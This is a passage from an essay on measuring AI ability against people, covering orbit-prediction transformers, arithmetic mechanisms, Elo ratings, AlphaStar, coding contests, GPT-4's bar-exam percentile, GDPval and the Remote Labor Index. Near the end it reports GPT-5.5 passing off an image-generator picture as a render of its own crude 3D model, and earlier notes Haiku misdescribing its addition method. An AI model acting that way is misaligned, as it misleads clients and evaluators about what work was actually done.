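In the larger test, the transformer had enough information to work out the forces. A planet's path is almost no guide to its mass, because light and heavy planets follow practically the same orbit around the sun, but the researchers gave the model the correct force at two points on each orbit. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so the model just had to apply the rule that twice the distance means a quarter of the force. The comparison program still had an easier job, because it didn't have to work out the distances from a list of coordinates. The result shows that the transformer doesn't readily use these quantities on a new task, but it doesn't show that the model contains no trace of them.

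The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and a number for ten of those moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' guesses at the missing numbers were mostly poor. The models could surely recite Newton's law, so they seem to have had trouble recognising when to use it. The test was small, covering only five solar systems.

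*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer missed the law despite so much data. Its subtitle points to inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some patterns over others. This fits a 2023 study, cited by Vafa and colleagues, that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The failure is therefore specific to a particular kind of model and training, and doesn't show that no system could get from prediction to physics.

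### What the mechanism predicts

The main argument for looking at process is that, as with the bookkeeping program that looked for round numbers, the mechanism predicts behaviour on cases that no benchmark contains. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a real example, a very small transformer that two researchers, Quirke and Barez, had taken apart. It could add five-digit numbers, but it failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the last column passes through all the others. Such sums are rare. The last two digits have to add up to at least 10, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and each of the other four pairs has to add up to exactly 9, which happens for 10 in 100. If all digits are equally likely, the share of such sums is

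$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. A test of 1,000 random sums has only a 4 percent chance of including one. A model that gets every one of these sums wrong and everything else right would therefore usually get a perfect score.

Haiku's method for adding also suggests where it might fail. To pick out 95, its rough estimate only has to be accurate to within about five. To add two ten-digit numbers the same way, it would need an estimate accurate to within five in several billion, plus some way to handle the digits in between. Carrying works equally well at any length. If Haiku had no other method, we should expect it to fail on long sums that it does in one step, but someone who believed its explanation that it carries would not expect this.

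Some evidence also suggests that process predicts success across many tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on the board game Othello. The networks chose legal moves more than 99 percent of the time, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same moves. It had retained only enough information to choose legal moves. Networks that made more use of the real board tended to do better on new tasks that depended on it, such as identifying which player had more pieces. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the task and the measure.

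Someone who prefers capability tests can accept all of this. Each prediction is about a result, so once we know that long carries cause trouble, we can add 77778 + 22222 to the test. On this view, studying mechanisms helps us write better capability tests, and Google DeepMind's principle of defining AGI by capabilities instead of processes still holds. This seems right when testers can try the cases that worry them. It is less satisfactory when a case is too dangerous to stage or when nobody will think of it until it happens. Evidence about the mechanism may then be the best testers have, though it can't replace a result.

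### Does the mechanism have to be human?

Millière and Rathkopf object to assuming that, when a model does as well as people by a different method, the difference itself shows that the model's method isn't general. They call this assumption "mechanistic chauvinism" and sum it up in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". They think a different method may be just as general, and that researchers have to find out by experiment whether it is.

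They consider the reply that people may be the only sensible standard, since human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. They agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but as a template for the search and not as a requirement. They also warn against writing physical details into the definition of an ability. If the definition of addition required neurons, no computer could add, and we would know this without any experiment. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) also question the assumption that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks originally meant for people.

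Haiku's addition illustrates the charge of bias well. Its method differs from the one people learn at school, but that doesn't show that it can't add. It needs only an estimate and a small table of last digits, much like the one children memorise. It doesn't look up whole sums, let alone whole conversations like Block's machine. Lindsey and colleagues also found the same last-digit features active in text with no explicit sum, such as when the model had to predict the year in a journal citation. The fair complaint is that the method may fail on long numbers, which would be just as bad if people added that way. Haiku's wrong explanation of its method is a separate fault, which matters to anyone who relies on models to report how they work.

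The charge doesn't apply to the orbit experiment, which didn't require the transformer to think like Newton. Any method that gave the right forces would have passed, and the program that succeeded only averaged similar cases. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires choosing which physical quantities to look for, and a defender of the transformer could object to that choice. But the transformer implied a different law of gravity for each sample, so it hadn't found a general alternative to Newton's.

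ConceptARC is harder to judge because its grades mix the two questions. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider unintended rules incorrect, only different from the rules people would use. Some of these rules are fragile. Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which would fail if the bottom shape were denser. But Gemini used an unintended rule that treated a cell as outside a shape if it belonged to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. That is close to how a mathematician would define the outside of a closed curve, and it works for curves of any shape.

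The published percentages allow a rough check of the view that human-like rules generalise better. On text, o3's grid was correct about 96 percent of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended one, although both kinds of rule fitted the examples. Gemini's figures are almost the same. These results look like strong support for that view.

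However, the answer key follows the intended rule, so a solver using an unintended rule loses marks whenever the two rules give different answers. A few examples often fit several rules, and the designers decided which one counts. More examples leave a solver less to guess about the designer's intent. Mondorf and colleagues found that a small network trained on three examples of each puzzle solved all ten test grids in 2 percent of puzzles, compared with 58 percent when it was trained on 24 examples.

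Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations and found that it represents puzzles similarly if they involve the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the puzzles look different. When a puzzle is compared with two others, it is closer to the one that shares its operation 73 percent of the time, where chance would be 50. When puzzles are grouped by the designers' own concepts instead, the figure is 65 percent. Nobody has yet shown that the model relies on these groupings when it solves a puzzle. If it does, it uses some general concepts that differ from the ones its testers were looking for.

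A test of intelligence should therefore penalize a model for using an unintended rule only if the rule is fragile. To be useful, though, a model often has to find the rule a person intended, because people give instructions by example all the time. If an assistant sees three tidied folders and sorts the fourth by a pattern their owner never noticed, it has done the wrong job, even if the pattern is general.

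## Ranking against people in games, contests and examinations

Percentiles are most meaningful in games and contests like chess, where all the players agree in advance on what checkmate is and how much it's worth. Designing ConceptARC, by contrast, meant deciding which of several possible rules was the right one. Even in chess, though, a player's percentile depends heavily on who else is playing.

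### From results to a rating

Thousands of chess players can't all play each other. The physicist Arpad Elo got around this by giving each player a number, or rating, based on past results. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first player's expected score in a game between them is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is $1/(1 + 0.1)$, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, A should collect about 91 points, which could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

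After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant. With a constant of 20, A gains about 1.8 points for beating B but drops about 18.2 for losing. A player who keeps doing better than the formula predicts will rise until the predictions match the player's results.

A rating doesn't give a percentile by itself, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave all the predictions the same. To get a percentile, one has to count how many rated players have a lower rating. If 180 players out of 90,000 have a higher rating than A, A is at about the 99.8th percentile of rated players. This percentile excludes people who never play rated games.

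### AlphaStar among 90,000 players

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar played it against people on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

Computers can click much faster than people, so the researchers worked out limits with professional players and the game's maker, Blizzard. AlphaStar could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, had to move a camera around the map to see everything in detail, and took about 110 milliseconds to react. These limits may have made a real difference. In December 2018 an earlier version, with looser speed limits and no camera to move, won all ten of its games against two professionals. A prototype with a camera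 then lost to one of them.

The final AlphaStar played anonymously, with a separate version for each of the game's three "races". The versions reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, or the 99.93rd, 99.86th and 99.76th percentiles. These percentiles are relative to the roughly 90,000 people on the European server who had played enough in recent months for Blizzard to place them in a league. About 60 to 220 of them had higher ratings than AlphaStar, depending on the version. DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on Battle.net, but did not mention in that sentence that the comparison covered only one region.

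Percentiles this high can hide large differences in strength. On the same server, a rating of 5,531 was at the 99.51st percentile and a rating of 6,500 was at the 99.96th. Blizzard's formula, which differs slightly from Elo's, implies that the higher-rated player would win about 96 percent of their games, although the two are less than half a percentile point apart. Lower down, the 200 points from 3,500 to about 3,700 cover six percentile points. A commentator quoted by Garisto (2019) could therefore call AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program to date and add that it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

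AlphaStar's percentile is more reliable than its rating, because large differences in rating near the top correspond to small differences in percentile. Each version's final rating came from only 30 games, so its margin of error is roughly 260 points in either direction. That margin is too wide to tell whether AlphaStar was better than a particular professional, but even for the weakest version, it leaves the percentile between about 99.5 and 99.9.

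### Who enters the contest

In competitive programming, people write programs to solve set problems, and software checks the programs against hidden test cases. Codeforces, a website that hosts such contests, rates entrants with a system similar to Elo's.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports two different rankings for DeepMind's AlphaCode. The system generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and submitted at most ten. In ten contests from December 2021, an average of 54.3 percent of entrants did better, so AlphaCode beat about 46 percent. The paper also estimates its rating at 1238, which put it in the top 28 percent of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. One likely reason for the difference is that keen competitors enter many contests, so they count many times in the first comparison but only once in the second.

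*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gives o1-preview a rating of 1258, 20 points higher than AlphaCode's, but places it at only the 62nd percentile. The two systems' percentiles therefore aren't directly comparable. Either the population of active users had changed, or OpenAI counted it differently.

OpenAI also entered o1-ioi, a special version of its o1 model, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils selected by their countries. The model had reached the 98th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests, but it placed at the 49th percentile in the olympiad.

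The two tests differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the entrants. OpenAI ran the Codeforces contests itself after they had taken place, while o1-ioi competed live in the olympiad, with the same ten hours and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the pupils. With 10,000 submissions per problem, its score would have risen from 213 to 362 out of 600, just enough for a gold medal. Still, it isn't surprising that selected contestants are harder to beat than users of a website anyone can join.

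The table shows how the standings changed with the systems and with the people in the comparison.

| System and year of contest | People in the comparison | Share it beat |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, 2021 | entrants in ten Codeforces contests | 46% |
| AlphaCode, 2021 | recently active Codeforces users | 72% |
| o1-ioi, 2024 | Codeforces competitors | 98% |
| o1-ioi, 2024 | IOI contestants | 49% |
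| o3, 2023–24 contests | active Codeforces users | 99.8% |
| OpenAI system, 2025 | 12 finalists, AtCoder heuristic division | 92% |
| OpenAI system, 2025 | 330 IOI contestants | 98% |
| OpenAI system, 2025 | teams at the ICPC World Finals | 100% |
| OpenAI system, 2026 | 12 finalists, AtCoder algorithm division | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, 2026 | IOI contestants | 100% |

The ICPC is a contest for teams of university students, so the 2025 result compares a system with teams instead of individuals. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and would have come first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

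The World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, bring together a dozen of the world's best programmers. Someone who came last there would still rank very near the top of almost any other group. In 2025 a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, won the heuristic division and OpenAI's system came second. A year later OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, won both divisions and received two "humanity surrenders" awards from the organisers, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

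At the 2026 IOI, a specialised system based on the language model Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. These figures come from the developers' own paper, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026), which also reports that the system competed during the olympiad under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the school pupils who took part.

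A leading language model does not necessarily beat every pupil at the olympiad. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse than the average contestant on every olympiad task except one. The researchers ran it at medium reasoning effort and had it write each program in a single attempt, while the pupils had five hours for three tasks and could submit up to 50 times for each.

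Ginsburg's results show how much a system can gain from repeated attempts. On the 2025 olympiad problems, a smaller model, Nano-CC, scored 130 points at first and 291 after further training. It then reached 468, enough for gold, with a procedure that repeatedly generates, tests and revises programs. The percentile therefore measures the model and this procedure together, much as GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 measured the model and its harness together.

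### Why the ranking works

These contests are unusually well suited to percentile ranking because everyone faces the same task and the entrants agree on how to determine the outcome. AlphaStar, however, needed artificial limits to make its task comparable to that of human players.

This agreement doesn't require a single right answer. In AtCoder's heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem that allows many, and Understanding AI calls the task open-ended. But the contest has a scoring rule, which a letter of advice lacks, so the organisers can rank the solutions as easily as if they had an answer key.

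The ranking also has to include enough people to give a precise percentile. A ranking of 90,000 players can separate the 99.8th percentile from the 99.9th. With 12 finalists, each person accounts for about eight percentile points, so beating 11 of them gives 92 percent and beating all 12 gives 100.

Finally, the ordering has to be mostly consistent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 91 percent of the time. Under Elo's formula, each player would have to be rated 400 points above the next, which is impossible because A would have to be rated above itself. The best-fitting ratings are equal, and they predict an even contest for all three pairs.

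StarCraft has cycles of strategies like this, and Vinyals and colleagues designed AlphaStar's training to deal with them. In one experiment, they trained a version only through games against itself. Its Elo rating was 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of a version that had also practised against earlier opponents. However, it won only 46 percent of games on average against whichever past version gave it the most trouble, compared with 71 percent for the version rated 1,540. A player can therefore have a good rating and still be weak against particular opponents.

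The cycles don't seem to have distorted the ranking much on Battle.net, where the win rates of both AlphaStar and strong human players closely matched the predictions from their ratings. But AlphaStar's opponents didn't know whom they were playing, so they couldn't study its habits over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who could. Ordinary players exposed this kind of weakness in OpenAI Five.

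### When a system beats everyone

OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points in AtCoder's algorithm division in 2026, and the best human scored 4,300. A system with 4,301 points would have had the same rank. Once two systems beat everyone, ranking them against people can't show which one is better or by how much. The top tier in Levels of AGI, where Deep Blue and AlphaGo arguably belong, has the same limitation.

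The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system had usually solved all the problems from earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. In this contest, it needed about three hours for one problem and longer for another. After the heuristic division, Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

Elo ratings also have trouble with a system that wins every game against people. The higher-rated player's expected score approaches 1 as the rating gap grows but never reaches it, so for any rating we give the system, a higher one would fit the results slightly better. Its developers can get a finite rating by having it play other programs that sometimes beat it. That rating is useful for comparing programs, but the system's percentile among people stays at 100.

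An examination can run out of room even sooner because it has a maximum mark. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had earned full marks, as The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. A perfect score therefore beats 659 people, or 98.9 percent of them, and no system could do better. Taken literally, Levels of AGI would put a flawless paper just below the threshold for its 99th-percentile tier. (The contestants are also all under 20, so the result doesn't compare the models with professional mathematicians.)

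### GPT-4 and the bar examination

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Examination is a licensing test for lawyers in many US states. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer written tasks. GPT-4 got about 298 points, and most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

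Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) also gives the 90th-percentile figure and reports that the legal technology company Casetext and the Stanford centre that worked with it called the result "a watershed moment". ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* attributes the figure to the researchers Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, who helped run the test.

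The percentile had much weaker support than the score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the examination's organisers don't publish percentiles and that OpenAI gave no source for its figure. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from "a recent exam administration". The closest match Martínez found was an Illinois chart for February 2019, in which 300 points is at the 90th percentile.

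Most people take the bar examination in July, and those who fail often try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters tend to score much lower than first-time candidates, so the same score ranks higher in February than in July. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

Even in July, roughly 23 percent of candidates nationally are retaking the exam. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only, Martínez had to estimate how their scores were distributed. He assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, based on official figures for the multiple-choice half, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. This put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.

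He then removed everyone who would have scored below 270, to compare GPT-4 with people who had passed. On his curve, that is 31 percent of first-time candidates. GPT-4 beats 62 percent of all first-time candidates, including the 31 percent who failed, so its percentile among those who passed is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45$$

This calculation reverses the earlier one about bookkeepers, with people who passed in place of people who have the skill. Martínez's abstract puts the figure at about the 48th percentile, but his table lists the 45th. His conversion chart shows the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the difference may come only from rounding GPT-4's score.

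| People in the comparison | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, but under the thresholds in Levels of AGI, its result for the whole examination would be Expert among February candidates, Competent among July or first-time candidates, and just below Competent among people who passed. People who passed are the best match for the framework's skilled adults, but there is a reasonable case for using first-time candidates, since nearly all of them have studied law.

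February candidates are harder to defend as a reference population for a claim about "test-takers" in general. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, though, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passed, is criterion-referenced, so it doesn't depend on a percentile. Martínez agrees that the grading would have to be wildly inaccurate to overturn it.

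His separate criticism of the essay grading concerns whether GPT-4 earned its score. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed guide for each question and first practise on 30 essays to make sure they agree with each other. Katz and his colleagues were lawyers, but they didn't report any training as bar graders. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, which doesn't say what scores those answers received. They also knew at first which essays were GPT-4's. They later gave samples to other lawyers who didn't know, and those lawyers' marks were as high or higher. This makes deliberate or unconscious favouritism less likely, but the other lawyers presumably had no official guide either.

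Martínez considers how GPT-4 would rank if its essay score were 9 points lower, though he doesn't claim to know the true score. On the written part alone, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates, and to below the 5th percentile of those who passed. On the whole examination, his conversion chart implies a fall from the 62nd to about the 52nd percentile of first-time candidates. Comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates instead of February candidates lowers it by 28 percentile points with the same score. The choice of population therefore probably accounts for more of the dispute over the headline figure than the essay marking does, unless the marks were off by much more than 9 points.

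These percentiles may also fail to measure skill as a lawyer. Human candidates take the test without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the passing score, because a licence doesn't require it. GPT-4 ranked lowest on the essays, which Martínez thinks are closer to lawyers' daily work than the multiple-choice questions are.

Anyone with the official answer key can check GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice half. When Martínez reran it, GPT-4 answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7 percent in the original study. He also found that accuracy depended on the prompt, ranging from 70.9 percent with a bare instruction to answer the question to 79.5 percent with worked examples and detailed instructions. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. Checking the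 essay score would require trained graders to mark GPT-4's essays alongside people's without knowing which are which.

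## GDPval and the judging of professional work

OpenAI has since organised blind marking of this kind on a much larger scale. For GDPval, a benchmark it released in 2025, professionals compare an AI system's work with that of someone in their own occupation, without knowing which is which. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes tasks such as writing a price quote for medical equipment, a private investigator's report on an insurance claim and an email about a government savings plan. Some parts, such as the prices in the quote, are right or wrong, but the graders also have to weigh structure, style and relevance.

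### Choosing the occupations and tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including law and software development, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. From each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, it includes the five or so occupations with the highest total earnings among those that consist mainly of computer work. GPT-4o labeled every task that O\*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance, were digital.

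Selecting occupations by wages is less arbitrary than making up a list of cognitive tasks. But each occupation gets the same 30 tasks, however many people work in it, so the overall score doesn't reflect each occupation's share of the economy.

Professionals in each occupation wrote the tasks. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work. Other people reviewed each task five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published human grading covers a public subset of 220, five for each occupation. These take a professional about seven hours on average.

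OpenAI looked for professionals with a record of promotion and recognition, who are probably better than most of their colleagues. A system that matches them would therefore rank higher among everyone in the occupation than it does among these professionals, much as an average contestant at the informatics olympiad would rank very high on Codeforces.

### How well the graders agree

A grader sees the request and the files, ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explains the ranking. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first round, each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, but they use only 220 pieces of human work.

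The comparisons were not completely blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who noticed these habits could have favoured or penalised the AI's work without meaning to.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score a comparison as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give scores $H_1$ and $H_2$, their agreement is

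$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so two graders who disagree about whether the AI won or tied still get half credit. On average, agreement between experts was 71 percent. Graders who tossed a coin would agree 50 percent of the time, and graders who picked at random among win, loss and tie would score 56 percent.

Even 71 percent probably overstates how well experts agree about the best models, because it includes easy comparisons involving weak models. GPT-4o, for example, had a win rate of only 12.5 percent, and two graders who each preferred its work in a random 12.5 percent of cases would agree 78 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the least capable models.

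The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent agreement between experts. The grader did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own answers, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### The results so far

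In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of its comparisons. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, had a win rate of 39 percent. Claude's work tended to look better, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and check them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instruction also improved its other formatting, so some of the original gap had little to do with knowledge of the occupation.

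By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied another 14 percent, according to Brand and Burnham. The usual headline figure is the sum, 74 percent, which counts a tie as a success. Experts again graded the work, but OpenAI hasn't said how many judged each piece. There seems to be no public win rate against people for any model released in 2026.

The newer figures compare models with each other. For GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged pairs of AI outputs, and the results were converted into Elo ratings. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 highest, at 1890. The comparison includes no human work, so that rating can't be converted into a percentile of professionals. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on a second version. By Elo's formula,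 Sol's work should win about 56 percent of comparisons with Astra's, even though Astra is the newer model.

OpenAI also has an internal successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This difference alone doesn't show how either model compares with professionals, because a gain of that size could take a model from slightly worse than professionals to slightly better, or extend a large lead it already had.

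### A win rate is not a percentile

An AI system that wins 70 percent of its comparisons with professionals may not be at the 70th percentile, because a win rate counts pieces of work and a percentile counts people. Good accountants sometimes write bad reports. If they do this often, even an excellent accountant will lose many comparisons with average ones, and a win rate of 70 percent will be hard to reach.

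Patwardhan and colleagues don't convert win rates into percentiles. The calculation below is independent of their paper and depends on several simplifying assumptions.

Let a professional's skill be the average quality of that person's work, and suppose that skill follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Individual pieces of work vary around their maker's average with standard deviation $e$, and the AI's work varies just as much. The AI's average is $m$ above that of the average professional. In a comparison with a randomly chosen professional, chance enters in three ways: how skilled that professional is, how good the professional's work is on this occasion, and how good the AI's is. The variances add up to $s^2 + e^2 + e^2$, so

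$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{s^2 + 2e^2}}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{percentile} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The percentile depends only on skill, so $e$ doesn't appear in it.

A win rate of 70 percent means that the first fraction is about 0.524. If $e = 0$, everyone's work is always equally good, the two fractions are the same, and the AI is at the 70th percentile. If $e = s$, then

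$$\frac{m}{s} = 0.524 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.91$$

which is about the 82nd percentile. If $e = 2s$, the square root is 3 instead of $\sqrt{3}$, so $m/s$ is about 1.57 and the AI is at about the 94th percentile. On the scale in Levels of AGI, the same win rate is Competent in the first two cases and Expert in the third.

The rule for ties matters too. The table converts GPT-5.2 Pro's result, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties, under three different rules.

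| A tie counts as | Win rate | Percentile if $e = 0$ | Percentile if $e = s$ | Percentile if $e = 2s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a loss | 60% | 60th | 67th | 78th |
| half a win | 67% | 67th | 78th | 91st |
| a win | 74% | 74th | 87th | 97th |

Counting a tie as half a win is the most natural choice, because two equally good systems then each score 50 percent. That still leaves a range from the 67th to the 91st percentile of the professionals OpenAI recruited.

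GDPval's results can't be used to estimate $e$, because each task comes with only one piece of human work, and graders compare it only with AI work. Chess doesn't have this problem because people also play one another. To estimate $e$, OpenAI would need several professionals to do the same tasks, and each of them to do several tasks, to see how much of the variation comes from the person and how much from the occasion.

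The model also assumes that graders perceive quality without error, which their disagreements make doubtful. Suppose there are no ties and the two pieces of work are evenly matched on average. Agreement of 71 percent then implies that the individual grader's mistakes and tastes account for about 39 percent of the variation in the differences that graders perceive. With that much noise, a 70 percent win rate would mean about the 75th percentile even if $e = 0$. (Some of the disagreement may not be noise at all, if two experts want different things from a report and both have good reasons.)

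The quality of an AI system's work may also vary more or less than a person's. If $e = s$ for professionals but the AI's standard deviation is twice as large, a 70 percent win rate would put its average at about the 90th percentile instead of the 82nd. Its worst work might then be worse than anything an average professional would hand in. An employer might reasonably prefer the average professional for that reason, which the percentile wouldn't reflect.

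The last assumption, that the AI has the same lead on every task, conflicts with the large differences between occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues found. The best models were close to professionals in government and retail but far behind in some other sectors. A single percentile would poorly describe a system that reached 70 percent overall by winning 90 percent of comparisons in half of the occupations and 50 percent in the rest.

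### Would a client accept the work?

A client couldn't tell from even an exact percentile whether a piece of work was good enough to pay for. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closer to measuring that. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the website Upwork. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds; in another, an arrangement of a song for particular instruments. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, and the median price was $200.

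Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. A project counts as automated if the AI's work satisfies the client's brief as well as the freelancer's did and "a reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to an overall judgement.

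This score is partly criterion-referenced, because the brief sets a standard that doesn't depend on how many freelancers could meet it. But the evaluators also use one freelancer's work as a reference, so the score involves a comparison with a person.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval. But the evaluators rejected almost all of the AI work, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3 percent of projects would agree about 94 percent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators can agree on which projects to accept. When evaluators compared two AI systems' work, with the option of calling it equal, they agreed 57 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance.

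At first, no system automated more than 2.5 percent of the projects, or six out of 240. The best result has risen quickly since then.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, and the November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8 percent.

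Part of the increase comes from the harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until the agent approved it or the money ran out. These changes can't explain why one model scored almost twice as much as the next in November, unless their harnesses also differed a lot.

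Scale's human evaluators did the grading in July. The Center for AI Safety had also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human verdicts on earlier models. On two newer models, it accepted 17.9 and 18.8 percent of projects, while people accepted 6.3 and 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to rank models, as Artificial Analysis does, even if it can't reliably estimate how many projects a client would accept.

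One project shows how a judge could be fooled. The client had ordered a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software produces from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model, so it used an image generator to make a good picture instead. Someone who looked only at the picture would probably have accepted it. To catch the problem, a judge had to inspect the 3D file. This checks what the client ordered, not how the system thinks, but the judge has to know that the picture should have come from the 3D model.

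### Why the figures are so far apart

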